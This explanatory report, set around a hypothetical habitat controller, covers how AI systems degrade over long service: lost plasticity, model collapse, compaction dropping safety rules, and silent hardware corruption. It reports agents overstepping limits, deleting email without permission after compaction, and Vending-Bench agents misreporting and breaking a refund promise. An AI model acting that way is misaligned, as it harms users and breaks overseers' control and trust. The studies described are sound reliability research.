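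Part of the explanation is dormant units. A unit is one of the network's artificial neurons. It adds up its weighted inputs and outputs a number, which in a common design is zero whenever the sum is negative. If training shifts a unit's weights so far that the sum is negative for almost every input, the unit nearly always outputs zero. While it does, a gradient step has no effect on its weights, because a tiny change in them wouldn't alter the output, so the unit stays stuck. An earlier version of the research, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), found that up to 25% of units had gone dormant after 800 scrambled-digit tasks at one training speed.

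*SingularClip* (2026) describes two further causes. Gradients accumulated on earlier tasks can point in the wrong direction for the current one. Weights also tend to grow during training, and in many networks a step of a given size has less effect when the weights are large. The paper expresses this as an effective learning rate, α_eff = α / ‖θ‖, where α is the chosen step size and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. If the weights double in size, the effective rate halves, and if they keep growing, learning eventually stalls.

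The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, is ordinary training plus a steady trickle of fresh units. After every update, the program revises a usefulness score u for each unit:

u ← 0.99 u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w|

Here h is the unit's output and Σ|w| is the total size of the weights that carry it to the next layer, so a unit scores low if its output is usually near zero or its outgoing weights are small. From time to time the program picks the lowest-scoring unit, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so that the new unit doesn't affect the network's output at first. New units are exempt from replacement for a while because they start with a score of zero. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, the program replaced 0.001% of the units per update, or about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

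This small amount of renewal eliminated the five-point gap and, combined with a mild penalty on large weights, kept the simulated robot improving to the end. On the photograph task, a penalty on large weights alone maintained learning for at least 5,000 tasks. Several popular training techniques, including the Adam optimiser, worsened the loss of learning ability.

These were small networks. Dohare and colleagues said that a systematic study of large language models would have cost too much, and that the loss may not appear at all over a small number of tasks. The remedy could also be dangerous in a life-support system. The usefulness score mostly reflects the last hundred or so updates, so a unit that matters only in a rare emergency would score low after a quiet month, and the program might erase it. The main experiments couldn't have revealed this, because they either tested the network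 on its current task or kept training it on all the old ones.

### Model collapse

Model collapse affects a succession of models, each trained on the previous one's output. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish an early stage, when the models lose rare cases, from a late stage, when their output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

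Rare cases disappear first because a finite sample can miss them. If an event has probability q and a model generates M training examples for its successor, the chance that none of them contains the event is (1 − q)^M. For an event that happens once in 1,000 cases and a dataset of 1,000 examples, that is about 37%. When the event is missing, a next model that copies its data faithfully will never generate it, and neither will its successors. Each model also makes its own errors, which the next one learns as if they were correct data.

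The researchers trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. They then had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. Training on the real articles lowered the first model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations did worse, though they still learned part of the task. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original articles into each round's training data, the decline was minor.

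The paper's summary warns of "irreversible defects" from indiscriminate training on generated text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that researchers running such experiments usually discard the old data at every step, whereas text on the internet accumulates. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. The error rose with each generation when they replaced the earlier stories with generated ones, but stayed level or fell when they added the generated stories to the originals.

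They also proved a version of this for linear models. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, generation i adds only 1/i² as much as the first, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65. Enlarging the dataset each generation isn't enough if generated data replace all the earlier data, including the originals. The contributions then shrink only as 1/i, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows slowly but without limit.

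The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests, since Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found that a little original data made a large difference. Accumulation prevents collapse but not all harm. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested it on pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly and the later pictures lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulating so much generated data can leave the final model worse than one trained on real data alone. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists regularly adding new real data as another remedy.

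Whether any of this applies to the habitat depends on what goes into its training data. The gas readings in the log are real measurements, even where poor settings led to them. The danger would come if engineers filled gaps in the log with days simulated by the controller's own model, because those days would leave out rare events such as serious leaks. Google's method also trains the model partly on examples it generates itself, after a filter discards some of them.

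### The "brain rot" study

Poor data written by people can do damage too. For the October 2025 preprint *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues continued training four small language models on posts from Twitter/X. They defined junk in two ways. Under the first definition, junk posts were short and had more than 500 likes, replies and shares, while the comparison posts were long and had none. Under the second, GPT-4o-mini classified posts as junk if their content was sensational or superficial, and it agreed with human graders 76% of the time. The junk and comparison sets each held about 1.2 million tokens. Every model then received the same short training in following instructions.

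The table gives results for one of the models, Llama 3 8B, with junk defined by length and popularity.

| Training posts | Science questions, reasoning step by step (higher is better) | Finding facts in long texts (higher is better) | Risk score on harmful requests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| 0% junk | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| 20% junk | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 |
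| 50% junk | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 |
| 80% junk | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 |
| 100% junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

More junk generally meant lower scores. In most of its wrong answers to the science questions, the model had answered without reasoning first. Unlike the dementia test for chatbots, this study measured the same model before and after, so it does show decline.

Xing and colleagues then tried to repair the model that had trained only on junk. The best results came from further instruction training with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, but the model still did worse than the undamaged one. Its reasoning barely recovered, with the gap on the science questions narrowing from 20.0 to 17.3 points. The gap narrowed from 22.9 to 9 points on long texts and from 27.4 to 17.4 points on harmful requests.

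Popularity does not directly measure a post's quality, yet popularity alone lowered the model's score on the science questions by 16.6 points. The researchers use this result to answer the objection that their findings show only that bad data give bad results. Their answer is fair, but there are other reasons for caution. Training on the comparison posts also did harm, so about 5 of the 20 points lost on the science questions had nothing to do with junk. Length alone lowered the score by 10 points, and a model trained on very short texts might skip its reasoning because it has learned to be brief.

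The second definition of junk, which is closer to what people mean by the word, had weaker effects. Once a fifth of the posts were good, the science score was as high as the untouched model's. Training on posts that GPT-4o-mini had rated as high quality raised the risk score from 61.4 to 83.8, and training on pure junk raised it to 84.4, so almost all of the increase came from training on tweets of any kind. The researchers call the work a pilot study and limit their claims to Twitter/X data and the models they tested. The results suggest that continued training on unsuitable text can damage a small model in ways that ordinary further training doesn't fully repair.

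### What an earlier copy can restore

Of these problems, loss of plasticity most resembles senility. It develops gradually over long service and can happen even when the environment stays the same. It can destroy existing skills as well as the capacity to learn new ones, as the robot that lost its ability to walk shows. Forgetting depends on what the network learns next, and brain rot depends on the quality of the data. Model collapse develops across successive models as each learns from the output of earlier ones. The resemblance between loss of plasticity and senility is limited, however, because engineers can restore a network's capacity to learn by resetting a few units at a time.

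They can also load an earlier copy of the weights, which completely undoes forgetting, dormant units and brain rot in the model. This is more promising than trying to train the damage away. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning in service is "loss of certification", because a model's test reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one specific set of weights. After the first nightly update, the habitat's approval documents describe a model that is no longer running. Restoring the approved weights also makes these documents accurate again, although the tests they describe were done under the conditions of ten years ago.

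A copy saved last month can pass every test of its present skills and still be a poor learner. In the experiment with 100 kinds of object, Dohare and colleagues began every stage with the most accurate version of the network from the previous stage, and the network still lost plasticity. Engineers therefore need to keep the original as well as recent copies, and to check a copy's ability to learn by training a duplicate on something new.

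The engineers would have to retrain the restored model on records from the years since the copy was made to recover the later learning without the damage. They would also have to mix in old examples so that the model doesn't forget what it learned earlier. The saved weights can't replace the original training data. If the engineers kept the first model but deleted the measurements used to train it, they could only generate imitations from the model, and controllers trained on those imitations wouldn't learn about the rare leaks missing from them.

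## What builds up during a long run

Even if the habitat's controller has frozen weights, small errors can add up in its working memory, its clock and its ten years of log entries.

### Leaks and planned restarts

The standard example of software ageing is the memory leak. A program reserves memory for each job and should release it afterwards. If a programmer forgot the release step, the memory stays reserved until the program stops. Suppose the controller fails to release one kilobyte each time it reads the gas sensors, which it does every five seconds. It would lose about 17 megabytes a day, so a computer with 16 gigabytes to spare would run out after roughly two and a half years. Engineers who tested the controller for a few months would not have noticed the leak.

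Restarting the program gives all the memory back. Huang, Kintala and colleagues (1995), in *Software Rejuvenation*, proposed doing this on purpose before the program fails, and modelled when it pays. In their model a program starts out fresh. After a while it becomes worn, which means that it still works but may crash. A planned restart makes it fresh again, and so does a repair after a crash. Four average durations matter:

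- T_fresh, the time a fresh program takes to become worn
- T_worn, the time a worn program takes to crash if nobody restarts it
- T_repair, the time it takes to recover from a crash
- T_restart, the time a planned restart takes

If an hour out of service costs the same in either case, the model implies that restarting a worn program reduces total downtime when

T_repair / T_restart > 1 + T_worn / T_fresh

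Suppose the controller takes 20 days to become worn and another 5 to crash, a crash takes two hours to fix, and a restart takes one minute. The left side is then 120 and the right side is 1.25, so restarting greatly reduces the time lost. Without restarts, the habitat loses about 29 hours of control a year, two hours at a time. With a restart as soon as the program becomes worn, it loses about 18 minutes a year. The model also implies that if restarting helps at all, there is no benefit in waiting once the program is worn. In practice, it is hard to tell when a program is worn because it still appears to work.

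### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot air defence battery that should have shot it down never fired. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, traced the failure to a timing error that grew with every hour of operation.

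After the radar first detected a missile, the computer predicted where it would be next and processed signals only from that patch of sky, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and on the time. The system's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer had to convert into seconds by multiplying by 1/10. In binary, 1/10 never ends, just as 1/3 never ends in decimal. The computer kept only 24 binary digits and cut off the rest, which made each tenth of a second too short by about 0.000000095 seconds, according to *The Patriot Missile Failure*. The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours, so the error had grown to

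0.000000095 × 10 × 60 × 60 × 100 ≈ 0.34 seconds

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

At around 20 hours the target fell outside the gate. By 100 hours the radar was searching more than half a kilometre from the Scud. Robert Skeel, a specialist in numerical computing, explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers had put a more accurate time conversion into some parts of the code but not others. As a result, the error did not cancel out when the computer subtracted one time reading from another, as it would have if every reading had shared it.

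Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, which removed the whole error. A 90-second restart every eight hours would have put the battery out of operation for 0.3% of the time. The crews had no reason to do it, because the original design assumed that a battery would move after a few hours, and nobody had told them how long the system could run before the error became a problem. Israeli crews had recorded a 20% shift of the gate after eight hours, and the Army received their data on 11 February. Since the shift grew in proportion to time, and the system lost its target at a 50% shift, the Army could have calculated a limit of 20 hours, but GAO reports that it did not. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack.

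American commanders could have collected similar data, but they left their recorders disconnected because they feared the devices would shut the system down. The lesson for the habitat is to run endurance tests that track errors against running time, because a short test measures the system before errors have built up.

### How an agent loses an instruction

In a language-model agent, the text history builds up. A model with frozen weights retains nothing from one step to the next, so at every step the harness (the software around the model that sets its instructions, memory, tools and settings) sends it the instructions, the history so far and the latest results. The model's context window limits how much text it can take into account at once.

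Such an agent might run the habitat's air supply, with an instruction from the crew on the first day never to let the oxygen reserve fall below 30% without asking. At first this rule makes up a good share of the text. Then the harness adds every sensor reading and response. If each pair takes 50 tokens and a new one arrives every five seconds, the history grows by about 860,000 tokens a day. After a few hours the rule is one sentence among thousands of near-identical entries, and the model may give it too little weight.

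Some recent models have context windows of a million tokens, which this history would fill in a little over a day. Before that happens, the harness performs compaction, replacing the history with a short summary written by a language model. The summary might record the oxygen level, the state of each pump and the job in progress, but leave out the crew's rule. If it does, the agent no longer has access to the rule, and nothing in its context indicates that one is missing. Each later compaction summarises the previous summary along with the newer history. Over ten years, the habitat's agent would undergo about 3,000 compactions.

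Many agents also write notes to a file or database, which can preserve mistakes as well as instructions. For example, an agent might note that sensor 4 reads high and should be ignored. If a technician repairs the sensor the next day but the note stays, the agent may disregard a correct warning months later, because in its context the note looks no different from a fact that someone has checked. This kind of decline is hard to see from inside the system because information can go missing while every component reports success, as *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) points out.

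### Accuracy and the length of the context

Researchers measure the effect of length by hiding a fact in a long text and asking about it. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave models 20 documents, one of which contained the answer to a question. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 76% of the questions correctly when that document came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it was tenth. It answered 56% correctly with no documents at all, so having the answer in the tenth document did not help. *RULER* (Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) is a wider set of tests that includes following chains of references and counting words. A 2024-era version of GPT-4 scored 96.6% on texts of 4,000 tokens and 81.2% on texts of 128,000.

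Newer models do much better. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a test of finding several similar passages in a million tokens, against 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a few months earlier. A controller that missed one instruction in four would still be unacceptable. However, the test is deliberately confusing, and a single clear rule should be easier to find.

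### Safety rules lost in compaction

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that her OpenClaw agent had begun deleting her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this incident. They asked an agent built on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, but not to act until told. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and the user then sent a message such as "continue" that gave no permission to delete anything.

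In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30. The summary had omitted the rule in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with violations. Repeating the rule straight after compaction reduced the violations only to 13. One summary had redefined the task as deleting promotional mail, which may help explain why a reminder was not enough.

Wang and colleagues then inserted rules into long conversations and task records and checked whether they survived compaction. On average, the compaction methods kept 17% of the rules. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none, while GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% in one setting and 6.7% in another. Rules survived more often when the history was shorter. On one set of agent records, about 90% survived at 10,000 tokens, and the share fell as the history grew towards 100,000. Strict wording and repetition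 helped somewhat.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. Each task set a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and later made a request that would break it. The table shows how often each model broke the rules in 27 trials per condition.

| Model | No rule given | Rule still in view | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
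| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Violations stayed at zero when the summary kept the rule, but when the summary lost it, they reached 38% in the five models whose summaries Chen had a separate language model check. Swapping summaries between models showed that the choice of summariser affected violations more than the choice of agent. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 53% of trials with DeepSeek's summaries, but in only 7% with its own.

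The models were far better at keeping to rules that their training already supports. Compaction raised violations of general safety norms, such as not disclosing personal data, by 6 percentage points, but it raised violations of arbitrary local rules, such as a spending limit, by 50 points. The habitat's most important instructions could well be local, since no general training covers its particular pumps and reserves.

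Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, so the 30% is not an estimate for ordinary use. With a 300-word limit, 88% of the rules survived and violations were 7%, compared with 23% and 28% with a 15-word limit. Chen also ruled out history length as the cause for GLM-5.1, because it broke no rules when its history was not compacted. However, that history had only 5,900 tokens.

An agent that runs for years goes through many compactions. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) compacted 20 real sets of agent instructions five times each, aiming to halve the text each time. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the compaction command of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. After one round, 53% of the safety rules survived, and after five, 10% did. The losses compounded, although later rounds removed a smaller share on average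 than the first. If every round had kept only 53% of the remaining rules, 4% would have survived.

More capable models did not keep more rules. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 45% in one round, while the much smaller GPT-5.4-nano kept 52%. The exact figures are uncertain, because the paper's results table gives 45 to 53% for the four language models but its limitations section gives 19 to 42%. The automatic scoring, which looked for key words, was also lenient. Human checkers found that some rules it had counted as preserved had lost an important qualifier.

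### Keeping the rules out of the summary

All three research groups found that the loss is largely avoidable if the harness stores rules separately. Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each user message, copy any rule into a list, and attach the list to every summary. This preserved more than 90% of the rules, and the models then gave the compliant answer to 93 to 96% of test questions. Chen's version copies the rules back in after every compaction, which adds about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero. Violations also did not rise when the rule was in the system message, a block of standing instructions that many harnesses do not compact.

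These methods only protect what the software recognises as a rule. Zerhoudi and colleagues sort the agent's information by type and copy the safety rules unchanged, which kept 96% of them over five rounds. But many safety rules look like plain facts. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" contains no "never" or "must", and GPT-5.4-mini recognised rules phrased this way only 62% of the time. Asking whether some action would become unsafe if the sentence were missing raised this to 90%. In the habitat, a one-in-ten chance of losing a sentence like "the spare oxygen tank has a cracked valve" is still too high, so the crew should check the list themselves.

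Another approach tries to stop errors from being copied from one summary to the next. *CliffCompaction* (2026) summarises only the work done since the last compaction and discards the older summary, so older information survives only if it has influenced the agent's recent behaviour. The paper reports that this works in programming sessions of several million tokens. However, a standing rule that nobody had mentioned lately would be lost, so a life-support agent could use the method only with a protected list of rules.

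### Running a vending machine for a year

Most of these experiments test one decision after a long history. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, designed the simulation *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) to see whether an agent can keep a simple job going for months. A language model runs a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the cash, none of which is hard on its own.

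Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average net worth, about $2,218 over five runs, while a human who tried the job once reached $844. But in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. Every model had runs that went wrong, usually after a small error such as misreading a delivery date. In one, Claude treated an order that had not yet arrived as lost, announced that the business was closed, and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. The original mistake stayed in the message history, and Claude built on it with each new message.

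These breakdowns did not cluster around the time the context window filled up, so lost information can't fully explain them. A larger window would not necessarily have prevented them.

Later models perform much better. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version that lasts a simulated year, Gemini 3 Pro led at the launch in November 2025 with an average final balance of about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in February 2026. An agent could not earn that much if it abandoned the business after a few months. But a profitable agent can still behave badly. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6, instructed to maximise its balance, promised a customer a refund and never sent it.

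### Does drift keep growing?

The most alarming figure on long-running agents comes from a simulation. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects that task success falls by 42%, from 87.3% to 50.6%, when systems of several cooperating agents drift from their original behaviour. Rath simulated 847 office workflows using the characteristics of older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and did not measure the decline in any working system. The size of the projected fall therefore depends on the simulation's assumptions.

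The comparison is also partly circular. Rath sorted the simulated systems by a stability index and compared the success of those with low and high scores. But the index counts new kinds of error and how often humans have to step in, so systems that score badly could be expected to fail more often. The paper is useful as a list of things to monitor, but its 42% should not serve as a forecast for the habitat.

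Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured real models and found that drift levelled off. At each turn of a conversation they compared the probabilities that a test model and a reference model, GPT-4.1, gave to the possible next words. The difference, D, is zero if the two models agree completely. In one task the test model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user pressed for a chattier style and personal anecdotes. Dongre and colleagues then fitted a straight line:

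change in D by the next turn = a + b × D

If b is negative, large differences tend to shrink, and D settles around −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a level of 20.4. Reminding the model of its instructions lowered the level to 17.6. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, reminders raised it slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7. Reminders worked more consistently when the models played customers of a shop or an airline, cutting the average difference by 6 to 12%.

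The rewriting task lasted only eight turns, which is too short to show what happens over years. A value of b near −1 counts against the idea that errors must always keep growing, but it isn't good evidence of a force that pulls the model back, because the formula would give the same value if D varied at random around a fixed average. A stable level can also be a bad one, since the models that settled were breaking the instructions more than GPT-4.1 did.

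Dongre and colleagues left the original instructions in view throughout, so their result fits well with Chen's, in which no model broke a rule it could still read. Drift may well stay within limits while the instructions remain in the context, then jump when compaction removes them.

### What a restart clears and what it throws away

A full restart frees leaked memory, resets the clock and empties the context, so it removes most of the faults described here in a minute or two. It also erases what the agent has learned on the job. After ten years, the habitat's agent may have recorded that pump 2 sticks in cold weather, that one resident works nights, and that the crew ignores alarms in the first minute because most are false. Each of these affects how the agent should run the air supply, and none is in the approved weights. An agent that restarts with an empty memory has no more experience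 than it had on its first day, and the habitat has changed since then.

Since reloading everything could bring the fault back too, the engineers should decide in advance what deserves to survive:

- The crew's rules should go back word for word, from a list that people maintain.
- Facts about the plant should go back with a date and a source, so that someone can test whether pump 2 still sticks.
- The agent's own conclusions, such as the advice to ignore sensor 4, should go back only after a fresh check.
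- Running summaries can go, since they mix all of these together.

In Rath's simulation, clearing drifting agents' context and returning them to their starting instructions reduced projected drift by 63%. Giving agents examples of their early behaviour reduced it by 70%. These figures are also projections, but they suggest that engineers could correct some drift without a complete reset. However, early behaviour is a poor guide if the habitat has changed and the agent was right to adapt.

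Restarts carry risks of their own. The controller is unavailable while it starts up, and a program that has run continuously for ten years may not start again cleanly. A restart also destroys the evidence of what went wrong, so engineers should first save a copy of the memory, the notes and the full context.

The right restart interval depends on how the fault grows. A leak or clock error often grows at a steady rate, so engineers can measure the rate, work out when the fault will become dangerous and restart the system well before then. No such rule is known for an agent's context, where one bad summary can cause damage at any time. To test whether an agent's saved notes are at fault, engineers can load them into only one of two otherwise identical agents and compare the agents' decisions, as in the comparison between the old controller and its restored copy. If the agent with the notes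 makes worse decisions, engineers can remove the notes a few at a time until they find the ones responsible, and keep the rest.

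## Failing hardware and changes to the software around the model

Restarting the habitat's controller clears its memory and reloads its approved weights, but a faulty processor will go on making arithmetic errors. A restart also doesn't undo a change an engineer has made to the software around the model.

### Processors that get sums wrong

A faulty chip can return a wrong result and keep running without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Programmers usually assume instead that a computer either works or stops. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) describes this fault in some of Google's processor cores, the separate calculating units within a processor. The cores had passed the manufacturers' tests, and the only symptom was an occasional wrong answer. Google found a few such cores per several thousand machines.

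*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers at Facebook, now Meta, traced missing files to a single processor core. A program that decompressed stored files first calculated each file's size and skipped any file whose size was zero. It calculated a size of zero for some intact files, which then went missing from the database, and the machine's logs showed no error. The faulty core, core 59, always calculated 1.1^53, rounded down to a whole number, as 0 instead of 156. It correctly calculated 1.1^52 as 142, so a test that used 52 as the exponent would have missed the fault.

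Facebook tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors. Meta (2025) later reported about one fault per thousand devices. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about one in a thousand of Google's chips silently corrupts data, and describes its counts as a lower bound. In tests of processors known to be faulty, the median one gave a wrong output about once in every 1,200 hours, or seven weeks, of testing.

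On one type of Google server, testing before deployment found only 12% of the defective machines. Later tests found 29%, and checks that programmers had built into important services found 10%. Indirect signs, such as crashes concentrated on one core, revealed the other 49%. A software bug should cause crashes on any core, so if a machine crashes five times in a month and nearly always on the same core, that core is suspect. In over 70% of such cases, further tests confirmed silent corruption.

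Meta (2022) compared long tests run during maintenance with very short tests run alongside normal work. The short tests found 70% of the faults within 15 days, while the maintenance tests took about six months to find the same faults. But 23% of the faults turned up only in the long tests and 7% only in the short ones, so a habitat would need both.

### Faulty chips in AI training

In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) monitored 35 million GPU-hours of AI training at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. (A GPU is the kind of chip that does most AI calculation.) They found 18 incidents of silent corruption and 13 faulty GPUs. That is one incident every eight days for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, or every 220 years for a single GPU.

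The habitat's residents shouldn't take comfort from the 220 years, because all the incidents came from permanent faults that recurred on the same devices. Most GPUs therefore never have such an incident, while a few have them repeatedly. The residents need to know which kind they have, which is hard to establish. On one faulty GPU, Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a multiplication whose correct result was −8.58 × 10^20. The chip occasionally returned almost zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity, but only for inputs in certain ranges.

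Standard tests miss many such chips, though estimates from ByteDance's engineers differ. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, report that synthetic stress tests missed over 60% of the defective GPUs, whereas Lei and colleagues say that standard diagnostic suites catch about 70%. The two papers may describe different tests. Zheng and colleagues instead rerun the exact work that went wrong, with identical inputs, on two groups of machines and compare the results. They report that this method has resolved 40 incidents.

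Hardware faults during training vary in how much damage they do. Ma, Pei and colleagues (*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, 2025) trained models on healthy machines and on machines that Amazon's cloud service had withdrawn as faulty. Most of the errors were small, but they could still leave the model with different weights, and some caused sudden jumps in training error. In simulations, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (*LLM-PRISM*, 2026) found that training withstands rare faults, but faults in certain circuits and number formats can ruin it even at moderate rates. If engineers notice a suspicious update at once, they can often just repeat it. This worked in experiments by Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, 2026) on models with up to 1.3 billion weights.

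If the habitat's controller has frozen weights, a faulty chip corrupts only the settings it calculates, and replacing the chip fixes the problem. But when the controller learns every night, the chip's errors also enter the weights and remain there after the chip is replaced, so the engineers need a copy of the weights from before the fault began.

### Is it ageing?

Zheng and colleagues attribute GPU data corruption to wear. Of the faults they confirmed, 25% appeared in tests before deployment, 25% in the first two months of service, 10% within six months and 40% after about a year. Once a GPU started corrupting data, it typically did so increasingly often. The manufacturer's analysis suggested that sustained heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance.

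Mitra and colleagues disagree, at least about Google's chips. They attribute the problem to manufacturing defects, some of which cause errors only after a period of use. They don't expect end-of-life ageing to be the cause, because the failures usually happen long before the end of a chip's expected life.

This dispute is partly about what to call these failures. Zheng and colleagues say that a GPU that starts to fail after a year has aged, while Mitra and colleagues would call it an early-life failure. Both groups found chips that passed their tests and went bad later, which is what matters to someone who relies on one. The ByteDance figures cover only 23 GPUs and about one year. Dixit and colleagues list a further stage, in which a chip past its rated life wears out as a whole. A ten-year-old controller may well have reached that stage, but none of these studies measured how often such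 chips miscalculate.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

The effect of an error depends on which binary digit, or bit, it changes. In the common 32-bit format, one bit gives a number's sign, eight give an exponent E, and 23 give a fraction:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + fraction)

For a weight of 0.5, E is 126 (01111110 in binary) and the fraction is 0, which gives 2^(−1). If the top bit of E flips, E becomes 254 (11111110) and the weight becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38.

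| Bit that flips | What 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10^−20, practically zero |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

Many bit flips do no noticeable harm. Flipping any one of 17 of the 32 bits changes a weight by less than 1%. Even a large change makes no difference while the weight multiplies an input of zero, or if the altered output leads to the same decision. A smaller change can also be more dangerous than a larger one. A weight of 10^38 tends to produce an extreme valve setting that a simple range check would reject, while a reversed sign could produce a setting that is wrong but plausible.

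Many AI systems use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps all eight exponent bits of the 32-bit format but has only seven fraction bits. Exponent bits make up half of the shorter format and a quarter of the longer one, so a random flip in bfloat16 is more likely to do serious damage. Faults can also be more complicated than the example. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU and catalogued the resulting corruptions, including some in which several bits flip at once.

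### What error-correcting memory and checksums catch

Error-correcting memory typically stores eight extra bits with every 64 bits of data. The memory hardware calculates the extra bits from the data and repeats the calculation when the computer reads the data back. This lets it correct any single flipped bit and detect any two. A flipped bit in one of the model's weights would normally be corrected before the model used that weight.

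Error-correcting memory doesn't help when the processor miscalculates, because the memory then stores a wrong answer with check bits that match it. The machines that Zheng and colleagues studied had error-correcting memory throughout, but their faults were in the calculating circuits. A checksum of the weights file can't show that the processor multiplies correctly either.

Engineers can, however, apply a checksum to the calculation. AI models spend most of their time multiplying grids of numbers, called matrices. If A and B are matrices and **1** is a column of ones, then

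(A × B) × **1** = A × (B × **1**)

The left side adds up each row of the finished product. The right side gets the same totals with much less arithmetic, by adding up each row of B and multiplying A by the results. Suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. B's rows add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying A by these also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty chip put 23 in place of 22, the first row would add up to 42 instead of 41, and the mismatch would expose the error.

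Numbers in bfloat16 carry only two or three significant digits, so rounding can make the totals disagree even on a healthy chip. Lei and colleagues keep the totals at higher precision and then repeat only the suspicious calculations, when the GPU would otherwise be idle. This slowed training by 0.86%. A habitat controller does far less arithmetic than a training cluster, so it could probably do every calculation twice on separate hardware.

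### Voyager 1's corrupted memory

NASA's Voyager 1 spacecraft, launched in 1977, shows how engineers can diagnose and repair an old machine they cannot reach. On 14 November 2023 it began sending a repeating pattern of ones and zeros instead of data. It still carried out commands, and the team suspected the flight data subsystem, the onboard computer that packages measurements for transmission.

On 1 March 2024 the engineers sent a command that prompted this computer to try different sequences in its program, in case this would bypass a damaged section. The reply differed from the earlier nonsense. An engineer with the Deep Space Network, which operates NASA's large antennas, decoded it and found a complete copy of the computer's memory. The team compared this with a copy from before the fault and found that about 3% of the memory was corrupted. They traced the damage to a single chip, which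 may have been hit by an energetic particle from space or may have worn out after 46 years.

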